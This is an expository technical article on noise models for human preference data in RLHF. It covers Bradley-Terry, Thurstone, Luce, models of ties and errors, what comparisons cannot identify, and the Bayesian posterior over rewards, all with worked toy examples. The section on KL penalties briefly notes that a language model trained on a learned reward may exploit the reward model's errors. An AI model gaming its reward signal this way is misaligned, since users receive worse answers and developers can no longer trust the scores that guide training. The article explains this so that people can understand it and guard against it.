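# Noise models for preference data and the reward posterior used as an alignment target

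## From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. Engineers fit a scoring function, the reward model, to those choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text with OpenAI's GPT-2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and OpenAI trained the first ChatGPT in nearly the same way.

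RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers who care mainly about reasoning and agent work often skip preference training. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) notes that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF to shape how an assistant talks and what it values, and that they disclose little about how they do it.

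### A model as a distribution over responses

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a three-token reply with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 has probability 0.02. For a fixed prompt, the model is a probability distribution over every response it could give, and preference training moves probability from some responses to others.

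The arithmetic from here on uses a toy example. The prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", and only three responses are possible: A explains it clearly, B is correct but rambles, and C dodges the question. Their true rewards, meaning how good they are to the people whose preferences count, are 2, 1 and 0. The model before preference training, called the reference model or π0, gives A probability 0.2, B 0.3 and C 0.5. Its average reward is 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.7.

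Nobody observes the true rewards. Training has to work from what people say about pairs.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Each record in a comparison dataset contains a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one a person chose. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts. Ziegler and colleagues had earlier asked people only to pick the best of four responses. They did not ask for scores because people in early experiments struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers, and tests on synthetic tasks showed that comparisons were almost as useful.

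Some interfaces record strength of preference. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes an eight-point scale from the early Claude models, which made labelers pick one response but let them show how much better it was. Almost every developer reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Labelers also disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. When the GPT-2 researchers chose among four texts on two of their tasks, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Any method that learns from such data needs an assumption about the disagreement. This assumption, called the noise model, gives the probability that a person prefers one response to another, given the rewards of both.

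Noise models are easiest to state in log-odds. If three people in four choose A over B, the odds are 3 to 1, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. An even split has log-odds of 0. In the Bradley-Terry model, the usual noise model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal A's reward minus B's. If A's reward is 1 higher, the model predicts that about 73% of people will choose A.

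A noise model lets us test a guess about the rewards against the data. The likelihood of a reward function is the probability of the recorded choices if that function were true. (Writers often call the noise model itself the likelihood.) Suppose two people independently chose A over B. A reward function that puts A ahead by 1 has likelihood 0.73 × 0.73, about 0.53, while one that rates the two responses equal has likelihood 0.25 and so fits worse. Fitting a reward model means adjusting a network to maximize the likelihood of the whole dataset. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its final internal state into a single number.

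Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such a network predicts the choices of new labelers. They split their labelers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the group left out 69.6% of the time. That is close to how often the labelers agreed with one another, which suggests that much of the remaining error comes from disagreement among labelers rather than from the network.

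### Raising the reward under a penalty

In the second stage, a reinforcement learning algorithm samples responses from the language model, scores them with the reward model, and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Without a constraint, this process ends with all the probability on A. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even if the reward were perfect, because a model gets the highest average reward by losing all variety and giving only the best response.

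A second danger is that a model trained on the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. Ziegler and colleagues likewise wanted their model to keep producing the kinds of text for which the reward model's scores remained valid.

The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. For a new model π, training maximises

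average reward under π − β × KL(π ‖ π0).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. It is 0 when nothing has changed. If training moves the toy model from (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the divergence is about 0.27. The KL coefficient β sets how much reward is deducted per unit of divergence.

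| Probabilities of A, B, C | Average reward | KL from π0 | Objective with β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 (no training) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.27 | 1.03 |
| 1, 0, 0 (always A) | 2.0 | 1.61 | 0.39 |

At β = 1, the moderate shift scores highest, and a model that always answers A scores lower than one with no preference training. At β = 0.1, the model that always answers A scores higher than the moderate shift, 1.84 against 1.27.

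The two stages can happen in different organisations or on different data. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, used an existing public reward model and collected no new human labels. Its RLHF stage used the prompts from HH-RLHF, a public preference dataset, but not the human choices. The training signal came entirely from the reward model and a length penalty, so the recipe also took on whatever assumptions went into fitting that reward model.

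### Two distributions called the posterior

Both stages can be interpreted in Bayesian terms, and using the same terms for both causes confusion. A prior is a probability distribution over hypotheses before seeing the data, and a posterior is the distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1.

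The same calculation applies to rewards. Take the two reward functions from before, one with A ahead of B by 1 and one with the two level, and give each a prior probability of 0.5. If one person picks A, the likelihoods are 0.73 and 0.5, so the posterior probability of the first function is 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.5), or about 0.59, only slightly higher than before. The posterior over rewards is the distribution over reward functions after seeing the comparisons. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) estimates it explicitly and uses its spread to measure how many different rewards would explain the same choices. Ordinary pipelines do not estimate this posterior. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that a standard reward model gives one score per response and neglects the uncertainty that comes from a finite dataset.

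The word "posterior" is also used in the second stage, where the reward is fixed and the distribution is over responses. The reference model serves as the prior, so A starts at 0.2, and the reward serves as the evidence. Korbak and colleagues proved that the distribution maximising the penalised objective has this form, with π0 multiplied by an exponential of the reward and then rescaled. They call it both a posterior and a target distribution.

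The posterior over rewards is based on comparisons people made, while the posterior over responses is based on a stipulated event that nobody observed. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) introduce an imaginary yes-or-no event, that a response is optimal, make it more probable at higher rewards, and then condition on its having happened. Ortega (2026), in *Notes on the Reward Representation of Posterior Updates*, works out the special case in which this kind of update is literally Bayesian. Even then, the change in behaviour determines rewards only relative to a baseline that can differ between contexts.

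From here on, "posterior" means the distribution over reward functions given comparisons, and "target distribution" means the distribution over responses given a reward. Writers often mix the two. Hahami and colleagues use "posterior" for both within a few pages, which is understandable because they study what happens when uncertainty about the reward enters the distribution over responses.

### Order in the data, sizes in the training

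A person who compares A with B reports only which one they prefer, but the penalised objective depends on how large the reward differences are.

If the rewards in the toy case were 2, 1.9 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, the order would be the same, and a person who always picked the better response would produce the same data. But the change in rewards can reverse which model scores higher. With β = 1 and the original rewards, a model that moves all of C's probability to B, giving (0.2, 0.8, 0), scores 0.42, compared with 0.70 for leaving the model alone. With the new rewards, it scores 1.14, compared with 0.97 for leaving the model alone. Whether moving the probability is an improvement therefore depends on the size of B's reward, which that person's choices don't reveal.

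*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (2026) states that, in general, comparisons identify the order of the rewards but not their zero point, their scale or the distances between them. Not knowing the zero point is harmless, because adding the same constant to every response's reward leaves the best model unchanged. Not knowing the overall scale is nearly harmless, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, and developers tune β anyway. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1. But changing β cannot correct a wrong ratio between two reward differences, and no single β works for every prompt if the scale of the errors varies from prompt to prompt.

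Comparisons record which response a person prefers but not by how much, so the noise model infers the gap in reward from how consistently people choose one response over the other. If 73 people in 100 pick A over B, the Bradley-Terry model puts A's reward 1 above B's. If only 52 or 53 do, the gap is about 0.1. A different noise model would infer different gaps from the same shares.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, doubt that choice shares can be reliably converted into reward differences. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and nearly everyone will prefer accurate health information to dangerously wrong medical advice. The choice shares match, so the inferred reward differences match, although the second improvement matters far more. They add that real datasets usually hold a single comparison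 for each pair of responses, so there is no share to observe. A reward model partly addresses this second problem by pooling evidence from many similar pairs. More evidence would not fix the spelling example, because it would only confirm that the two shares are alike.

People can report how strongly they prefer one response to another if asked in the right way. Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state how much money they would pay for the better response, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The labelers said each judgement took roughly 6 to 10% longer than simply choosing a response. Nearly all preference training doesn't collect these judgements and instead relies on the noise model to determine the strength of preferences.

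## How noise models turn reward differences into choice probabilities

The common noise models all assume that a person comparing two responses forms an impression of each, equal to its reward plus its own random error, and picks the response with the higher impression. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the person picks B only when B's error exceeds A's by more than 1. So the probability of choosing A is the probability that B's error minus A's is less than A's reward minus B's. The choice of error distribution determines the link function, which gives this probability for every reward difference.

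The errors can represent different sources of randomness. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe labelers who each judge consistently but have a personal bias for or against each response. The randomness then comes from which labeler gets the pair, so disagreement between people counts as noise. They add that the same formula follows if the scores are fixed and the comparison itself is random.

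### Normal errors: Thurstone's model

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, used this picture to measure things that have no ruler, such as the excellence of handwriting or of children's drawings. An observer who compares the same two specimens many times does not always give the same answer. Thurstone treated the inconsistency as a source of information about distance. Each specimen's impression varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve, and the distance between two specimens is

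S_A − S_B = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B).

S_A and S_B are the scale values, which correspond to rewards here. σ_A and σ_B are the spreads of the two impressions, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Errors can be correlated because, for example, a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens. The shared part of the error cancels when the two are compared. x is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to its left equals the share of judgements that favour A. If that share is 70%, x is 0.52.

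Thurstone's simplest version, Case V, gives every specimen the same spread and uses that spread as the unit. With independent errors, the distance is 1.41x, or 0.74 at a win rate of 70%. Other writers, including Sun and colleagues, set the spread of the *difference* between the errors to 1, which gives 0.52. These are the same model in different units, now usually called the probit model.

Thurstone treated the normal distribution as a definition rather than an assumption, at least for a single observer. No scale existed beforehand, so he defined one as the spacing that makes the observer's impressions of a specimen normally distributed. He thought experiments could test this definition, because a spacing that works for one specimen should also work for its neighbours. He also suggested trying other distributions, such as triangular ones.

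Unequal spreads cause a different problem. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, a companion paper, gives an example with three specimens, where impressions of B vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of A, and impressions of C vary 1.5 times as much as impressions of B. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times as large as the gap between A and B. A model that assumes the same spread for every specimen would estimate equal gaps.

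Language-model data probably have this problem. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that some prompts are much harder to judge than others, and compares the standard practice to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker. Sun proposes training a second function to estimate how noisy the judgement of each response is, and dividing the reward difference by that estimate. Ordinary reward models fix this noise at 1 for every response. The proposal comes from preliminary notes that report no experiment with it.

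### Gumbel errors: the Bradley-Terry model

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives each item a positive strength. The probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength. Lambert writes the strength as e raised to the reward, so the log-odds that A beats B equal A's reward minus B's.

The Gumbel distribution is one error distribution that produces the formula, though the formula can be used without assuming anything about errors. Statisticians use this distribution to model the largest of many random values, such as the highest flood in a year. It has a longer tail on the high side, and the probability that an error falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)).

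The derivation is easiest if the choice becomes a race. Turn each impression u into a waiting time T = e^(−u), so that the highest impression has the shortest wait. For a response with reward r,

P(T > t) = P(error < −ln t − r) = exp(−e^r × t).

This is an exponential waiting time, the kind that describes radioactive decay, and its rate is e^r. A higher reward means a faster clock. The chance that A's clock rings at about time t, while B's has not yet rung, is

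e^(r_A) × exp(−(e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) × t) dt,

and adding this up over all times gives

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

The last expression is the logistic curve. In the toy example, A and B have rewards 2 and 1, so their rates are 7.39 and 2.72, and 7.39 / 10.11 gives the same 73% as before.

The logistic form also makes fitting simple. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences, but advises treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

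Making the Gumbel errors τ times as large has the same effect on choice probabilities as dividing every reward difference by τ. A person choosing from any set then picks response i with probability proportional to exp(r_i/τ). Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning call this person a Boltzmann-rational chooser, after the Boltzmann distribution in physics, which has the same form. When two responses differ in reward by 1, the person picks the better one 88% of the time at τ = 0.5, 73% at τ = 1 and 62% at τ = 2. This probability approaches 100% as τ approaches 0, and 50% as τ grows.

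Comparisons cannot determine τ, for the same reason they cannot determine the overall scale of the rewards. People who train reward models usually set it to 1 without comment, but anyone who simulates labelers has to pick a value. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), which tests ways of choosing questions for people, tuned τ until about 95% of the simulated answers agreed with the true reward. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another far less often, although agreement between two people measures something different from agreement with a true reward.

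### Three or more responses

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same formula without mentioning errors. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If someone picks coffee twice as often as tea when those are the only drinks, they must still pick coffee twice as often as tea when milk is also available. It follows that each option has a fixed strength, and that the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options on offer.

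Yellott (1977) compared Luce's Choice Axiom with Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment. Independent Gumbel errors always satisfy the axiom. When people only compare pairs, some other error distributions give identical predictions, so pairwise data alone cannot establish that the errors are Gumbel. Once people also choose among three options, only the Gumbel distribution satisfies the axiom.

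Yellott also derived Gumbel errors from a weaker condition. Suppose a tray holds one coffee, one tea and one milk, and someone replaces it with a tray holding ten identical cups of each drink. It seems reasonable that the chance of taking coffee should not change. Within Thurstone's framework, only Gumbel errors guarantee this.

The axiom looks less plausible when only one option is duplicated. If a person likes the three drinks equally, each has a one-in-three chance of being chosen. Under the axiom, adding a second, identical coffee raises coffee's total share to one half, but few people would want coffee more because there were two cups of it. The same problem can arise when labelers pick the best of four responses, as they did for Ziegler and colleagues, and two of them are nearly identical.

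The Plackett-Luce model extends this approach to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks a favourite from the whole set, then a favourite from what remains, and so on. In the toy example, A comes first with probability 0.67 and B then beats C with probability 0.73, so the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.49. This works because the exponential clocks in the race are memoryless, so when A's clock rings, the time left on each of the other two has the same distribution as at the start.

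A ranking of nine responses consists of eight choices, so counting its 36 overlapping pairs as independent labels overstates the evidence. Lambert's textbook covers training on whole sets of responses under the name "K-wise loss".

### Ties and slips

Thurstone's method does not allow the answer "equal", though Thurstone conceded that when two impressions are very close, people probably do not always choose the higher one. In 1967, P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper added a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties. In their model, people state a preference only if their impressions differ by more than the threshold, and otherwise they call a tie. Roger Davidson's 1970 model instead treats "tie" as a third option, whose reward is the average of the other two rewards plus a constant that sets how common ties are.

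The two models can give noticeably different predictions. Suppose both are set so that equally good responses tie a third of the time. For A against C in the toy example, where the reward gap is 2, the Rao-Kupper model predicts that A wins 79% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 6%. Davidson's model predicts 67%, 24% and 9%. Among comparisons with a winner, A's odds of winning are 7.4 to 1 under Davidson's model, the same as under Bradley-Terry, and 12.4 to 1 under Rao-Kupper.

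*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used a simpler method for ties. People watched two clips of one to two seconds and could prefer one, call them equal or say that they could not compare them. The researchers counted "equal" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the pairs that people could not compare. When ties are rare, half-votes pull two rewards together in the same way as Davidson's model does.

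They also changed the link function. A plain logistic curve implies that mistakes vanish as the reward gap grows. Christiano and colleagues argued that human raters have a constant probability of error, however obvious the answer, and so assumed a 10% chance that a person responds uniformly at random. Half of those random answers land on the better clip anyway, which gives

P(A over B) = 0.05 + 0.9 × logistic(r_A − r_B).

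The probability now ranges from 5% to 95% instead of from 0 to 100%. The 10% is an assumption that the paper does not support with a measurement. Early experiments suggested that the change helped, but the ablation tests, which remove parts of the method to see what each contributes, do not include it, so the paper does not report how much it helped.

### The same win rate under different models

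Inverting each model gives the reward difference for a given win rate. The difference is the log-odds of the win rate under the logistic model and Thurstone's x under the probit. If some answers are random, the calculation first removes them. For example, if 10% of answers are random, split evenly between A and B, and A's overall win rate is 70%, then random answers account for 5 of those 70 points. A therefore wins 65 of the 90 points from real judgements, or 72%, which gives log-odds of 0.96.

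| Win rate of A over B | Logistic (Bradley-Terry) | Probit (error difference has spread 1) | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.64 | infinite |
| Gap at 95% ÷ gap at 60% | 7.3 | 6.5 | infinite |

Most of the difference between the logistic and probit columns comes from their different units. If the probit curve is stretched by a factor of 1.7, it stays within one percentage point of the logistic curve everywhere. Yellott recounts that Luce's 1959 book included a table showing how close the two models' predictions are for pairs. The last row is more informative because a change of units cannot affect it, and the two models differ by about 12% in that row.

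Allowing for random answers makes a much bigger difference. Under the logistic model, a rise in the win rate from 90% to 94% adds 0.55 to the reward gap. If 10% of answers are assumed to be random, the same rise adds 1.66. The win rate then has a ceiling of 95%, which no finite reward gap can reach, so a 95% win rate implies an infinite gap. Christiano and colleagues never got infinite rewards because they penalised large network weights and rescaled the rewards to a constant spread. But the size of a gap near the ceiling then depends heavily on the penalty and on the assumed 10%.

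The models also disagree about pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose A beats B 95% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. Under the logistic model the odds multiply, so the odds that A beats C are 19 × 19, or 361 to 1. This is Luce's product rule, and *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* (Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, 2024) explains that it characterises the Luce model when people choose only between pairs. Under the probit model the reward gaps add up to 3.29, which gives odds of about 2,000 to 1. If 10% of answers are random, the odds cannot exceed 19 to 1, however much better A is.

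Distinguishing odds of 361 to 1 from 2,000 to 1 would take a lot of data. A thousand comparisons of A with C would produce about three wins for C under the logistic model and, more likely than not, none or one under the probit. Public leaderboards that rank whole language models come closest to having enough comparisons. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and over 1.7 million comparisons, or about 200 per pair of models. Reward-model datasets have only one comparison per pair, which is far too few. The ceiling is easier to check, because a few hundred labels on obvious pairs would show whether people still make mistakes one time in twenty.

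### How hard one surprising label pulls

A fitted reward model can score A well above B when a label favours B. Training on that label reduces the gap, with a strength given by the slope of the label's log-likelihood, which is how quickly the logarithm of the label's probability rises as the gap shrinks. The next table gives this slope for the three link functions, with the probit stretched by 1.7 to match the scale of the logistic.

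| Fitted gap in A's favour | Logistic | Probit (stretched) | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.58 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 2.22 | 0.04 |

When a label contradicts the estimated reward gap, its pull on the fit levels off at 1 under the logistic model as the gap grows. Under the probit model the pull keeps growing, roughly in proportion to the gap, because the normal distribution makes very large errors so unlikely that only a smaller gap can explain the label. If the model allows for some random answers, the pull peaks at about 0.63, near a gap of 1.5, and then fades towards zero, because a label that contradicts an obvious difference most likely came from someone who was not paying attention.

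When A's reward exceeds B's by 4, one label for B cancels the pull of 55 labels for A under the logistic model, 106 under the probit model and 14 under the model with random answers. These numbers are the odds in favor of A that each model predicts.

Fading also weakens the labels that would correct the network when it has wrongly fitted a large gap. The logistic model falls between the two extremes. It limits the damage one mislabelled pair can do, while correct labels still push against a badly wrong fit at nearly full strength.

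### Learning a distribution of scores

All these models give each response one number and then add noise whose shape the researcher chose in advance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains the network to learn the shape as well. The method prompts a language model to grade a response from 1 to 9, takes the model's next-token probabilities for the nine digits, and rescales them to add up to 1. This gives each response a distribution over grades instead of the single grade the model would write.

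The probability that A beats B is the probability that a grade drawn from A's distribution exceeds one drawn independently from B's. Training raises the probability that the response people chose beats the one they rejected. When a single reward is needed, the method uses the average grade. Using the most probable grade instead lowered performance by 8.7 to 17.5%, mainly because it produced too many ties.

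The paper's continuous version, in which grades can take any value, includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. If every response's grades follow a Gumbel distribution of the same width and only the position varies, the race described earlier gives the logistic formula. The nine-grade version that the researchers trained does not include the Bradley-Terry model, because grades stop at 1 and 9 and equal grades count as a win for neither side. For example, two responses whose grades are spread evenly from 1 to 9 would each win about 44% of the time and tie about 11% of the time.

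The researchers trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 130,000 comparisons. The version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2% on four tests of reward-model accuracy, against 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models in their comparison. Because those systems differ in much more than their noise models, the researchers also trained the same 32-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry objective, changing nothing else. This lowered performance by 1.1 to 2.1%, so the new likelihood helps modestly.

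A learned distribution also does not determine how large the reward differences are. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, and B always gets grade 5. The model fits this perfectly if A gets grade 6 with probability 0.7 and grade 4 with probability 0.3, which makes the average grades differ by 0.4. It fits equally well if A gets grade 9 with probability 0.7 and grade 1 with probability 0.3, which makes them differ by 1.6. The Bradley-Terry model gives a single gap, 0.85, but only because its noise has a fixed shape.

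The paper addresses this with region flooding tuning, a further training method that uses a label of good, normal or bad for each response. Training moves the response's probability towards grades 7 to 9 if it is good, 4 to 6 if normal and 1 to 3 if bad. This barely changed the 32-billion-parameter model's average on the four accuracy tests, which went from 74.2% to 73.9%. It had a larger effect on role-play dialogues, where human experts supplied the quality labels. A smaller model trained this way on a mix of role-play and general data scored 70.2% on them, compared with 67.9% for a Bradley-Terry model that used the labels to weight its comparisons and 66.3% for one without them.

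The quality labels also made the model's confidence more accurate. When models classified responses as good, normal or bad, the average gap between their confidence and how often they were right was 26.7% for the original Qwen model, 10.6% after training on comparisons and 5.2% with the quality labels added. The researchers did not run a Bradley-Terry model on this test, so the improvement could come from preference training in general rather than from the new noise model.

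## The posterior over rewards given a set of comparisons

A noise model gives the probability of each label if the rewards are known. Bayes' rule reverses this and gives the probability of each reward function once the labels are known. Let r(x, y) be the reward of response y to prompt x, and let comparison i record a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. With Bradley-Terry noise and independent labels, the posterior over rewards is

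p(r | data) ∝ p(r) × ∏ᵢ σ((r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)) / τ).

Here p(r) is the prior, σ is the logistic function, τ is the noise scale, and ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled to sum to 1.

Ordinary training finds one point of this distribution. *RewardUQ* writes the standard loss as the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the dataset. This is the negative logarithm of the product above with τ = 1, divided by the number of comparisons, so the network with the lowest loss has the highest likelihood. If the prior is flat, this network is also at the peak of the posterior. Adding a penalty on squared network weights gives the peak under a normal prior on the weights.

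### What comparisons cannot determine

Some reward functions fit exactly as well as each other, however much data there is. Take any reward function and add an amount c(x) to every response to prompt x. The amount can differ from prompt to prompt. For any two responses,

[r(x, A) + c(x)] − [r(x, B) + c(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B),

so every factor in the likelihood stays the same. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the three answers about the sky fit no better than 102, 101 and 100. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the zero level of a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt. It follows that a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another do not show which response is better. Sun and colleagues see no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. A comparison across prompts would tie their zero levels together, if people can make sense of the question.

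The second gap concerns scale. Multiply every reward by a positive number k, and multiply τ by k as well. Then

(k × r(x, A) − k × r(x, B)) / (k × τ) = (r(x, A) − r(x, B)) / τ,

and again the likelihood does not change. The data identify only the reward divided by τ. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 with τ = 1 describe someone with mild preferences who judges fairly consistently. Rewards of 20, 10 and 0 with τ = 10 describe someone who cares ten times as much and judges ten times as erratically. The two people produce the same labels with the same probabilities, so a Bayesian who thought the first description twice as likely before seeing the data will still think so after a million comparisons.

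### Separating the noise scale from the reward

The unit of reward has to come from something other than the comparisons. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) get it from a constraint on the reward. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, personalises a model for one user. They start with a library of existing reward functions, such as 16 for story writing, and rescale each to have mean 0 and spread 1. They then assume that the user's reward is a weighted sum of these functions, with non-negative weights w that sum to 1.

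Each comparison then becomes a list d of the differences between the two responses on the library's rewards. The method divides d by its largest absolute value and sets the log-odds of the user's choice to w·d / τ. As before, choices can determine only the ratio v = w/τ. But since the weights add up to 1, the entries of v add up to 1/τ. If a user's choices give v = (3, 1), then τ = 1/4 and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

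This works only if the comparisons vary enough. If clarity and brevity always rise and fall together, the user's choices can't show how they divide weight between the two. Shen and colleagues prove that, given the part of w that the comparisons inform, the rest has the same distribution under the posterior as under the prior. Their prior treats all the rewards alike and centres log τ on log 2. They use a sampling algorithm to draw the weights and τ from the joint posterior.

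The constraint sets the units by convention, giving every user the same total weight to distribute, so the method fits erratic choices with a high τ and never with weak preferences. Dividing by the largest entry also removes the size of the differences, so a pair that differs slightly on every reward gets the same predicted probability as a pair that differs greatly in the same proportions.

The researchers had already fine-tuned one copy of a model for each reward, and all users share these copies. The method builds each user's model by averaging the copies' parameters, with the posterior mean of w as the coefficients and no further training. Language models simulated the users and judged the results. With 100 comparisons per user, they preferred the personalised model to an equal-weight average in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories.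 Against coefficients from maximum likelihood, the posterior mean won only 28.4%, 44.7% and 43.4%. The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error in w, but a better estimate of w does not necessarily make a better merged model.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response its own normal noise and uses another way to supply a unit, adding judgements of single responses against two fixed thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response exceeds 0 in 97.7% of judgements and 1 in 84%. Its reward is then two standard deviations above 0 and one above 1, so the reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.

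*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses graded preferences. For each one, it shifts the reward difference by a known margin, then divides by an unknown scale for the prompt. One comparison cannot identify the scale, because a change in the reward difference can offset any change in the scale. Several comparisons can identify it if some combination of them cancels the rewards but not the margins. For example, suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 3 for A over C. Adding the first two scaled differences and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves 1 divided by the scale. With margins of 1, 1 and 2, the margins cancel too, so the scale stays unknown.

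### Ten wins out of ten

Even with τ fixed at 1, a small sample can still leave the size of a reward difference very uncertain. Suppose A beats B in 10 of 10 comparisons. The likelihood of a reward difference d is then σ(d) to the tenth power, which is 4% at d = 1, 62% at d = 3 and 94% at d = 5. It keeps rising towards 100% as d grows, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite.

A prior gives the posterior a peak. With a standard normal prior on d, the logarithm of the posterior is 10 log σ(d) − d²/2 plus a constant. Its slope is zero where

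10 / (1 + e^d) = d,

which gives d ≈ 1.63 and a predicted win rate of 84%. The answer depends heavily on how wide the prior is.

| Labels, all for A | Likelihood alone | Peak, prior spread 1 | Peak, prior spread 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.40 | 1.56 |
| 10 | infinite | 1.63 | 3.28 |
| 100 | infinite | 3.36 | 5.16 |

Tripling the prior's spread raises the estimate by about 50% with 100 labels, doubles it with 10, and nearly quadruples it with one.

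Most pairs in preference datasets have only one label, so they belong in the table's first row. Each has an infinite maximum-likelihood gap when taken on its own. Sun and colleagues add that estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, while datasets usually have only N/2 comparisons for N responses.

Reward models give finite scores because other parts of the training act as a prior. The network has to score similar responses similarly, so conflicting labels on similar pairs limit the gap in reward between two responses. Weight penalties and early stopping also limit it. When gradient descent fits a single label, with the gap as the only parameter and a starting value of 0, the gap reaches 2.2 at time 10, 4.6 at time 100 and 6.9 at time 1,000, where time is step size multiplied by the number of steps. An engineer who stops at time 100 rather than 1,000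 is choosing a smaller gap from the same data. *RewardUQ* trains its models for one pass through the data.

Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough Bradley-Terry data, a suitable network predicts choice probabilities accurately if the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding (a list of numbers that represents each prompt and response). The larger the embedding, the more slowly their bound on the error shrinks as data is added. For a reward with smoothness 2 and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, a thousand times more data would reduce the main term by about 1%. Real networks may do far better than this worst case, but we can't tell from the theorem how large the reward errors are at realistic sample sizes.

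### The Laplace approximation

The posterior for a single gap is easy to compute, but a reward model can have billions of parameters, and no formula gives their exact posterior. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on its peak. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, derive it by expanding the loss around its minimum. The slope there is zero, so the first term that matters is the curvature, and

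p(θ | data) ≈ Normal(θ*, H⁻¹).

θ* is the fitted parameter vector, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log-posterior at θ*. Sharper curvature means less uncertainty. In the 10-of-10 example, the prior contributes 1 to the curvature and each label contributes σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) ≈ 0.137. The total is 2.37, so the spread is 1/√2.37 = 0.65. The exact posterior has mean 1.71 and spread 0.66, so the approximation works well even though the true distribution is slightly lopsided.

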